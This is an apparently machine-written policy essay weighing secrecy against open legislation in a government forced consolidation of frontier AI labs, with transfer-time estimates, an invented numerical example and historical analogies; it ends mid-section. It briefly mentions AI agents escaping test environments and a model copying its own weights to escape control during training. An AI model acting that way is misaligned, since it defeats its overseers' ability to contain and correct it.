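# Secrecy and speed in preparing a forced consolidation of AI labs

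## Forced consolidation of AI labs and the proposal to prepare it quietly

In a forced consolidation of AI labs, a government compels several frontier labs to join under one supervised body, through merger, nationalization or imposed management. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, none of which is state-owned. Until recently, mostly AI safety researchers and national-security planners discussed taking them over. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models brought the idea to a wider public, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a survey in The Cairo Review of how close either government has come.

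Most of the debate over forced consolidation of AI labs is about whether a government should do it. A government that has already decided to, or thinks it might one day have to, must also choose whether to prepare in secret. If the labs saw a takeover coming, they could publish their models, move assets abroad or rush to finish a training run, and the state might then take control of very little. One proposal is to plan in private and act before the labs can respond. The alternative is to legislate openly, accept that the labs will follow the debate, and rely on the law's authority to restrain them.

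### What a state would have to take

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a pending bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains a useful list of what a lab owns. It would require developers to hand over on request a model's underlying code, its training data, its weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its architecture and training. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

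Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and there is too much hardware to move abroad quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. Staff could still quit after a government took over their lab, taking with them know-how that exists mainly in their heads.

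To succeed, a forced consolidation would need exclusive control of the model weights, control of the computers, and enough researchers willing to keep working. Weights are harder to secure than data centers because they are files, and a copy on a foreign server survives the seizure of the original. The preemption window is the time between the first credible warning a lab receives and the moment the state controls what it needs. The case for secrecy depends on keeping this window short.

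Consolidation could take several legal forms. In a merger by order, the government compels the labs to combine into one company, which might keep private shareholders. In nationalization, the state becomes the owner. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes one version, in which research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories and computing would become a regulated utility like water or electricity. Under imposed management, the owners keep their shares, but a state-appointed administrator takes charge of decisions.

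In the loosest arrangement, control without ownership, the state decides who may train, use or release a model, but the company stays private. This is not consolidation by itself, since the labs remain separate, but a government with enough of these powers might see little reason to go further. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum that starts with milder controls such as licensing computing power. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Others use it for the slow growth of government control through rules and contracts, with no shares changing hands. This wider sense is the relevant one for whether a consolidation would come as a surprise.

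Whether a single project would be good is disputed. The most careful treatment is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Merged labs would have less reason to race each other at the expense of safety, and one project would probably be harder to steal from. Belfield adds that a project the United States ran with its allies could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by big technology companies. But a single project would also concentrate power. It would remove the rivals with the skill and motive to expose malpractice, tie the remaining project closely to the government, and make a coup easier. It might also prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the model weights. R Street Institute objects on economic grounds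 that officials, rather than competition, would decide which technical ideas get a chance. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they stress their uncertainty.

### How labs could act first

A preemptive move is anything a lab does because it expects forced consolidation and that would make it harder or pointless. The main ones are these:

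- A lab could publish its weights, after which no order could recall the copies.
- It could send weights to a data center or affiliate abroad, out of reach of domestic courts.
- It could sell or license its most valuable assets to another company and leave the state a shell.
- It could speed up training or release, so that its strongest model is finished, or in customers' hands, before officials arrive.
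- It could delete weights, training records or the keys that unlock them.
- Its researchers could leave together for a rival, a start-up or another country.
- It could understate its models' abilities to government testers, so that a takeover seems unnecessary.
- It could go to court, lobby the legislature and rally customers and staff.
- It could offer the government a stake or a seat at the table in the hope of avoiding anything worse.

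Treating these different moves alike makes the case for secrecy look stronger than it is. Publication is permanent, unlike a lawsuit, and suing and lobbying are ordinary legal rights. A government that kept its plans quiet to stop weights from leaving the country could later give that reason in public. It would find it much harder to defend secrecy meant to keep anyone from reaching a judge in time.

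A government could also try to prevent the worst moves without a takeover by issuing a freeze order, a temporary ban on moving, selling, publishing or destroying assets that leaves ownership unchanged. In principle, it could then debate ownership openly, though the freeze would still have to take effect before the weights were moved.

### The argument for surprise and its rival

Surprise, in this context, means action that the affected firms had no credible warning of, whether or not the legal power behind it was public. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

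1. Labs that had credible warning of forced consolidation would make preemptive moves.
2. Some of those moves are quick to make and impossible to undo.
3. The government could keep its preparations from the labs until it acted.
4. Once it acted, it could secure what matters before the labs responded.
5. What surprise saved would be worth more than what it cost in democratic legitimacy and trust.

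All five have to be true at once, and it isn't obvious that they are. If labs would need months to do serious damage, or have no wish to do any, secrecy achieves little. A leak could be worse than openness from the start, because the labs would be warned anyway and have good reason to think the government meant to bypass them, and the public would learn that officials had been planning to avoid a debate. Speed also doesn't require secrecy, since a government can act fast on powers that everyone knows about.

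There are options between fully open legislation and a secret plan. A legislature could pass a standing authority, a legal power enacted before an emergency so that it can be used at once. Officials could keep a pre-drafted order ready for signature. The legislature could also require ratification, meaning that it would vote on the executive's action afterward and could undo it. The labs would then know that a takeover was possible and on what grounds, but not when it might happen. Supporters of open legislation can accept most of this, but they reject a plan whose existence, legal basis and aims all stay hidden until the day it is carried out.

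Writers have argued directly about whether to centralize AI development and how much control governments should have, but they have said far less about how much warning the companies should get. Forethought compares one project with several but says little about how a single project would come about. Schneier and Sanders made their case in a newspaper, and they would have the state take over the labs after investors had abandoned them, when the owners would have less to defend. Ackerman (2026) also argued publicly for nationalization, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

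Belfield has the most developed route to a single project, and it is gradual, with little element of surprise. It starts with an agreement on a pilot, scales up investment depending on how the pilot goes, and only later brings in the remaining projects, with access to advanced chips as a key incentive to join. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades, and a government that thought it had years would probably not plan a surprise. The case for secrecy is therefore about emergencies, and its evidence has to come from wartime mobilization, emergency law, bank rescues, and the few times states have seized industrial firms in a hurry.

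### Where the United States stands in late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might not take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order can give a government considering consolidation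 early access to the labs' models, but it provides no power to take them over.

The labs also had an early look at the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that Politico had published a nearly identical draft on May 22, eleven days before the signing. Officials presumably guard a seizure plan more closely than a voluntary testing scheme, so the leak is weak evidence about how long such a plan would stay secret. It still casts some doubt on the third step of the argument.

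In practice the government went further than the order's text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In The Cairo Review's account of the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards, the government gave Anthropic no specifics, and agencies, cloud providers and White House officials worked out who had authority as they went along. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These actions gave the government control without ownership, and they suggest that officials can get a lab to stop something without a settled procedure.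 Getting a lab to hand over everything it has would go considerably further.

The same summer, on June 5, Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund; Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies. But the discussions were preliminary and concerned companies giving up shares voluntarily, according to 新京报's *知情人士：美国政府考虑入股人工智能企业* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's summary of American reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first raised that idea with Trump in early 2025. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* described some of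 the companies as caught off guard. A minority stake would not merge the companies, but remarks like these can count as warning, whatever the official who makes them intends.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, found that it had no statutory authority, no budget and no place in the structure of government. Its four leaders answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate dealings with the companies and other groups. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, was at the time investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Both companies, along with Meta, Nvidia, Google and Elon Musk, had recently signed a one-page safety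 accord with Trump that has no penalties or timeline. The Force could not order a merger itself. Any compulsory order would need another legal basis, perhaps the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defense.

On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is the newest sign of the White House drawing AI oversight closer to itself, but it concerns who supervises testing and is not evidence of a takeover plan. News coverage can't settle whether such a plan exists, since the purpose of preparing quietly would be to keep it out of the news.

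Two proposals in Congress openly mention nationalization. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if such a system seemed likely to arise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft for directing the same department to study nationalization. The Cairo Review interprets the language as an early sign of contingency planning, not of immediate policy.

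The Hawley-Blumenthal version would make the planning public by requiring an agency to study nationalization and send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days, updated every year. It would also let the government demand a lab's weights, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. If the government already held a copy, it would have much less reason to fear that a lab would delete its own, but just as much reason to fear that the lab would publish the weights. Other bills would not change who owns the labs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment.

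### China's preference for steering

Beijing steers its AI labs instead of taking them over. It has far more leverage over private firms than Washington does, through registration rules for models, cybersecurity reviews, procurement, party channels inside companies and influence over who gets computing power. The Cairo Review argues that this leverage gives Beijing less need to seize anything. Chinese labs also depend on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

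The same analysis lists conditions that might change this, including a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, a lab that became indispensable while resisting guidance, and evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, according to the analysis, tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions would come before any formal expropriation. The Chinese case is evidence against the idea that a state with strong powers naturally favours secrecy, because a government that can already see inside its labs and direct them has less to gain from surprising them.

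### Why control may grow step by step

The soft nationalization thesis applies a similar logic to the United States. It predicts that the government will gain control over frontier labs one measure at a time as its security worries grow, and will turn to outright nationalization only as a last resort. The main reason is that the government can control a lab without owning it. Officials care about cyberattacks, weapons, and keeping the technology from rivals, and they can address those concerns without acquiring a consumer chatbot business. Taking over a whole company would be slow and legally complicated, and some labs are part of much larger corporations.

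The Cairo Review says government control would probably begin with visibility, meaning reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Conditional permission would come next, giving the government a say over some training runs, deployments and releases of weights. Operational integration would follow, with classified development work, dependence on defense contracts and secure facilities for selected models. Hard nationalization would become a serious option only if all this failed, or after a crisis. The process could speed up if a model crossed a recognized danger threshold, regulators learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or there was a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

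If that is right, one sudden takeover is unlikely, and most planning for it would go unused. Events since June fit the prediction fairly well, but it may treat AI too much like an ordinary industry. The reasons given for expecting restraint are mostly legal and economic obstacles, which a government would probably get around if it believed superintelligence was dangerous and months away. The Cairo Review itself says the main American risk is that labs keep so much autonomy that a crisis forces "rushed, legally improvised, and politically contested intervention".

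Gradual control also changes what surprise could achieve. Labs can see where things are heading from each new reporting duty or release restriction, so they would have years to think about a takeover before any happened. But officials also learn from each one where the weights are and who can copy them, and may gain a legal power they can use during a takeover. This gives labs a longer preemption window but reduces the time a government needs to close it. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly a lab could get its most valuable assets out of reach.

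## The time labs would have to act first

If a lab hears of a takeover on Monday morning and officials secure its weights on Thursday morning, the preemption window is three days. Any preemptive move the lab can decide on and finish in that time might succeed. Officials can shorten the window through secrecy, which delays the lab's warning, and through speed, which lets them secure the weights sooner.

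Secrecy can't fully replace speed. Even if officials keep their plan secret, their first visible act warns the lab, which can then act until they take control. If officials needed a week to get hold of the weights, the lab would have a week even after a perfect surprise. Speed alone can shorten this window more than secrecy alone can, but only if officials already have the legal power they need. Otherwise, the window includes the time it takes to pass a law.

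### When the window opens and closes

A warning is credible here if it would lead a lab's managers to think a takeover is likely enough, and near enough, to act on. Trump's June remarks about equity stakes were probably too vague to qualify, but labs can use vague warnings to prepare too. A lab could set up a foreign affiliate or keep a backup of its weights abroad for ordinary business reasons. Months later, a surprise takeover would not undo those preparations, and the lab would need only an hour to finish moving abroad.

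The Cairo Review argues that the real issues in nationalization are custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. By that standard, a lab's window to act on its weights closes once it can no longer copy, publish, move or delete them without the state's permission, even if its shareholders still own everything. Other assets have their own windows, since officials might lock down the weights in an afternoon and then wait months to find out whether the researchers will stay.

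The government's order against Anthropic on June 12, 2026 gives a rough idea of how much time a lab might have. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early that Friday trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5, which it had released three days before. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and its sister model Mythos. Anthropic received the legal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost access to Fable by about 10. Anthropic therefore had under five hours if the order was the first credible warning, about nine if the 1 p.m. call was, and longer if the morning's conversations count.

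The letter itself was quick to prepare. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter that required one named company to get a license before any export or transfer of the two models, even to its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Officials never took custody of anything, because Anthropic switched off the models itself and kept the weights. The episode is therefore evidence of how fast a government can restrict access, and a takeover would probably be slower.

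### How long each move takes

Sending a 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, and under four and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The leading American labs don't generally say how large their models are, but 2 terabytes is a reasonable guess. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese lab Moonshot published in July, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and would take about 21 minutes to send over the faster connection. On the day of the release, seven providers were offering the model through a single marketplace. Moonshot had promised the weights earlier that month, so the providers had time to prepare. An unannounced publication might spread more slowly, but a few complete downloads would be enough to make it permanent.

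The faster connection could have transferred a 2-terabyte file about twenty times in the nine hours between the 1 p.m. call and the shutdown on June 12.

Publishing a lab's most valuable asset would presumably require senior people to agree and engineers to override the security system, so a day is a more realistic estimate than the half hour needed for copying. Egress limiting, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) discusses, could also slow publication by capping the total amount of data that can leave a data center. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, sending out 2 terabytes would take 200 days. However, egress limits are a defense against thieves, and managers who control a limit can lift it. To slow down the lab itself, someone else, perhaps the cloud provider or a government inspector, would have to control the limit, and someone would have to watch for people carrying drives out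 of the building.

Except for deleting files, a lab's other options are slower. A board could approve a transfer of shares within days. Finishing a training run ahead of schedule takes weeks and requires many chips in places that officials can find. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president stop outside training runs by controlling the supply of computing power, without nationalizing any company, but adds that the feasibility of this is disputed.

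Moving an entire lab abroad would take years. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a lab would have to ship millions of chips, while smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand, and that hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. Officials would almost certainly notice. Without asking Congress, they could block the chips with export controls and the money with emergency economic powers. Redwood Research also thinks a lab that fled without its chips would lose its competitive position.

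This argument is convincing for companies but less so for model weights. Redwood Research argues that moving weights would be illegal and probably detectable, because a very capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. But by the time anyone detected it, the copy would already exist, and a lab that only wanted to deny the state exclusive control wouldn't need to stay in business.

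The times below are rough estimates for a lab that has made up its mind but has prepared nothing.

| Move | Time needed | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights | Minutes to hours | No |
| Copy weights to another country | Minutes to hours | Only with foreign help, and never with certainty |
| Delete weights or keys | Minutes | Only from a backup |
| Release a finished model through the lab's own servers | Hours | Yes, by cutting off access |
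| Transfer shares | Days | Usually, through the courts |
| Staff resign together | Days to weeks | Not by compulsion |
| Rush a training run | Weeks | Mostly, by locking up the result |
| Move data centers abroad | Years | Officials can stop it on the way |

### What the state could undo

Labs use the word "release" both for offering a model through an app and for publishing its weights, but a government can reverse only the first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, update the safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. A lab that rushed to offer its newest model to customers before a takeover would therefore have achieved less than it seems. Fable 5 was on the market for three days, and the government needed only one day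 to get it withdrawn.

The state can also reverse its own restrictions. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on both models, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, reached after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. Officials can lift a mistaken freeze but nobody can unpublish a model, which is a good argument for erring on the side of an early freeze. A mistaken freeze still does harm, though. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the June order by warning against relying too much on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

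Rushed training is harder to classify. If a lab finishes its model early, the state can seize it, lock it up and run the safety tests that the lab skipped. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control before its training was even complete, by copying its own weights to other hardware. Locking up the lab's copy would then be too late. Deletion is permanent when there is no backup, but the state loses an asset and no dangerous model gets loose, so a government that wanted consolidation for safety might not mind very much.

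### The five premises

All five premises in the argument for surprise concern the window or what happens during it. Premise 1 depends on how likely warned labs are to make each move, and premise 2 on whether some of the moves are both irreversible and very harmful. Hidden planning (premise 3) keeps the window from opening early, and fast action (premise 4) closes it before labs complete the worst moves. Premise 5 is that surprise prevents more harm than it causes through lost legitimacy and trust. The harm it prevents has to be measured against the best open alternative, which might also be quick, and supporters of surprise could easily skip that comparison.

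### How harmful publication would be

Irreversibility is the easier half of premise 2. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses watermarks in the weights and methods for identifying which model a modified copy came from. People can defeat both with some effort, and even a perfect watermark would only help officials trace a copy, not recover it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warn that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond to an emergency. They want the protections in place before anyone builds such a model.

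The other half, that publication would be very harmful, is less certain than it sounds. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. For general capabilities, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, estimated a gap of eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On these figures, a lab that published a model it was already selling would make its capabilities openly available four to eight months before another open model probably would have matched them.

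The gap may be even smaller for some dangers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the company's open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. CAISI compared publicly released models, but a government planning a takeover would worry most about unreleased ones. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April. Even a few months can matter a great deal, because defenders use the time to find and repair weaknesses. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had built working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't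 yet reached users. A model half a year ahead of it would presumably be more dangerous. The gap also might not close on schedule, because other developers could build on the published weights and stay ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

The harm also depends on the government's reasons for consolidation. Axios noted that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in January that China was roughly six months behind the United States. If the government wanted to protect that lead, one lab could give most of it away in an afternoon by publishing a finished model. If it wanted to stop American labs from racing each other, publication would do less damage to the plan, though it would give newcomers a better starting point.

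Premise 2 is therefore strongest for an unreleased model that is well ahead of everything else. It is weak for a model that is already on sale and has open rivals close behind it. It fails for most of the slower moves, which a government can stop or reverse.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the premises interact. Suppose labs might make three moves. Harm is scored on a scale where publishing the weights is 100. "Chance" means the probability that labs make a given move if the window is long enough.

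| Move | Time needed | Chance | Harm | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights | 1 day | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Move assets abroad | 10 days | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| Rush training | 30 days | 30% | 20 | 6 |

A plan's expected harm is the sum of the last column for every move the labs have time to make within its window. A 90-day open process leaves time for all three moves, so its expected harm is 17. A 7-day open process leaves time only for publication, so its expected harm is 5. Perfect surprise, with a window of less than a day, has an expected harm of 0.

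Suppose the plan is secret but has a 40% chance of leaking 30 days before officials mean to act. The labs would have time for everything if it leaked and for nothing if it didn't, so the expected harm is 40% of 17, or 6.8. This is much better than the slow open process and somewhat worse than the fast one. Going from 90 days to 7 without any secrecy removes 12 of the 17 points, and perfect secrecy could remove at most another 5. So even perfect secrecy would be worthwhile only if the loss of legitimacy and trust came to less than 5 points on the same scale.

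### Which inputs decide the result

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the ranking is.

| Change | Open, 7 days | Secret plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.8 |
| Leak is 20% likely | 5 | 3.4 |
| Leak comes 20 days early | 5 | 4.4 |
| Officials act within 7 days of a leak | 5 | 2 |
| Leak makes every move twice as likely | 5 | 13.6 |
| Publication is 1% likely | 1 | 5.2 |
| Publication is 10% likely | 10 | 8.8 |
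| Publication does half the harm | 2.5 | 5.8 |

With the original numbers, secrecy works better when the chance of a leak is below 5/17, or about 29%, before counting any loss of legitimacy. A realistic estimate of that chance would depend on how many people have to know. But the timing of a leak matters about as much as its likelihood. A leak 30 days ahead does so much damage because it gives labs time for the slow moves, which a fast open process never allows. If the leak came less than ten days ahead, the secret plan would do better however likely a leak was.

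Officials could also act sooner if the plan leaked. The example has them keep to their original date, which would be foolish. If they could act within a week of the story breaking, the expected harm would fall to 2, because the labs would have time only for publication. Being ready to act early would therefore help a secret plan more than halving its chance of leaking. But a leak might anger or frighten the labs more than an open announcement would, and if it doubled the chance of every move by the labs, the secret plan would be far worse than the open one.

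Supporters of surprise could point out that in the original example, the secret plan makes publication less likely, even though its total expected harm is higher. The chance of publication is 5% under the fast open process and 2% under the secret plan, where it can happen only if the plan leaks. A government that cared much more about publication, the one irreversible outcome, than about the others could reasonably prefer the secret plan.

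The number of labs also matters, because a forced consolidation has to surprise several companies at once and any one of them could publish. The 5% figure is the chance that at least one lab publishes. If each of four labs instead had a 5% chance and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 19%. The fast open process would then score about 18.5 and the secret plan about 12.2.

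The example assumes that each move is impossible before a certain day and fully available after it. In reality, a lab could get part of the way, and its managers might need longer to agree than to act. Allowing for this would change the totals, but the chance of publication would still matter a great deal. At the assumed 40% risk of a leak, and again leaving out legitimacy, the fast open process is better if the chance of publication is below 8%, and the secret plan is better if it is above that. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and no frontier lab has yet faced a real takeover.

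## What firms do when they expect a takeover

Premise 1 is that labs would make preemptive moves if warned. Most of the evidence on this has to come from other owners who expected the state to act against them. Wealthy taxpayers and North Carolina timber growers are among the better documented cases. The closest thing to direct evidence is what Anthropic did in February 2026, when the Pentagon publicly threatened it.

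### Why a promise not to seize is hard to believe

Suppose a government wants companies to spend heavily on AI, so it promises never to take their models. Once the companies have trusted the promise and built the models, the government no longer needs the promise and may well be better off breaking it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best at the outset, but sticking to it stops being the best choice once others have relied on it. Firms that understand this won't believe the promise and will protect themselves early.

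*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, and nobody would if they were sure the government would never provide flood defenses. But people know the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and army engineers then put up dams and levees. The paper's other example, patents, is closer to AI. Once somebody has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but if a government did this, people would soon invent less.

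In the two-period version of their model, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, firms make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. Firms look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add a term to the left-hand side for the effect of π₂ on x₁:

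(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

Waiting does no harm only if this extra term is zero, which requires either that firms' early decisions don't depend on what they expect or that those decisions don't affect society. Neither condition is likely to hold if π₂ is a takeover and x₁ is where a lab keeps its weights.

Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even if firms don't know the date of a takeover, as long as they have some idea of how policy will respond to events. A government could therefore keep its takeover plan completely secret and still face labs that had guessed what it would want to do in a crisis.

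### Taxes on wealth

A takeover has the same structure as a capital levy, which is a one-off tax on everything people own, usually meant to pay off government debt. Owners can't avoid a levy that comes without notice, because the wealth already exists, but they can send their money abroad if they expect it.

Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, found that in theory a levy need not reduce later saving and investment if everyone knows beforehand what kind of emergency would trigger it, outsiders can verify that the emergency is real, and the government can't cause it. In practice, property owners fought the levies, and in a democracy their objections were bound to cause delay. The delay gave them time to move capital abroad, which reduced what the tax could raise. Meanwhile the emergency receded, and the levy lost its justification. Keen (2013), writing for the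 International Monetary Fund, adds that inflation was eroding the debts while the debates went on.

The exception was Japan after the Second World War. An occupying power imposed the levy while important parts of the democratic process were suppressed, so there was no long debate during which owners could escape it. Because outsiders were responsible, savers also had less reason to think that a later Japanese government would do the same, and the levy did little damage to later governments' reputations.

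This history gives some support to the case for surprise, since secrecy worked where openness failed. But American officials who seized the labs could not blame an occupying army, and would bear the damage to their reputation themselves. The history also counts mainly against a slow open process, and is poor evidence about an open process that takes a week or begins with a freeze order.

The evidence is also limited. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, says that Eichengreen's paper has been particularly influential in policy circles and that many other surveys of capital levies date from the mid-twentieth century. Research on individual cases continues, including a study by Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, of a levy that France imposed in 1945.

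Eichengreen's conditions for a harmless levy would be hard to meet for AI. A government could announce that a specific dangerous capability would trigger a takeover, and independent testers could check for it. But the labs would know the threshold and could keep a model just below it, or hide what the model could do.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

The best measurements of preemption come from forestry. Under the U.S. Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but until it arrives they may cut down whatever would attract it. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied owners of North Carolina pine forest that might attract red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines. A single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber that the law would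 forbid cutting.

In their model, an owner cuts early if

γδ(B_D − B_A) > C_D

Here γ is the chance that woodpeckers move in, and δ is the chance that the government then finds them. B_D is the value of the timber, B_A is the income the owner could still earn from the land under the restrictions (from quail hunting, for example), and C_D is the cost of cutting before the trees are fully grown. The owner acts early if the probability of losing control times the loss is larger than the cost of doing so. The same rule applies to a lab, with the chance of a takeover on the left-hand side.

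To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots, which recorded whether each owner harvested between 1984 and 1990. They measured the risk of regulation by counting the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for tree age and species, site quality, owner type and timber value. With no colonies nearby, a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut. With 171 colonies within 15 miles, typical of the areas where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9%. The difference was about six points for stands aged 30 and 70. The results for 10 and 15 miles were statistically significant, but the one for 5 miles was not, possibly because restrictions already prevented some owners that close to the birds from cutting.

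Owners in high-risk areas also harvested trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines every 40 years instead of every 80. In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, the extra cutting removed habitat that could have held 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there had 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

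*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) also found that landowners acted preemptively, developing their land about a year sooner than they otherwise would have.

These owners were responding to a standing risk of regulation, with no announced date. An announcement can have a much bigger effect. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report from 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. If labs behaved like that, an open debate about consolidation could be disastrous.

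Cutting trees early, however, was legal and profitable. A lab that publishes its weights gives away the asset it is trying to protect, so by the landowners' reasoning it has nothing to gain. Somebody might still publish out of principle or spite, or to prevent a government monopoly, but the forestry evidence doesn't apply to them. It is better evidence for moves that leave the owners with something, like selling assets or setting up abroad. This weakens the argument for surprise, because a state can stop or reverse most of those moves. The exception is secretly copying the weights abroad, since the lab loses little by doing so and keeps its options open.

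### India's banknotes

On the evening of November 8, 2016, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television, without warning, that the country's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes made up 86% of the cash in circulation, according to *Cash and the Economy*, by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues. KCUR, an American public radio station, reported in 2019 that the aims included ending corruption, counterfeiting and a large shadow economy.

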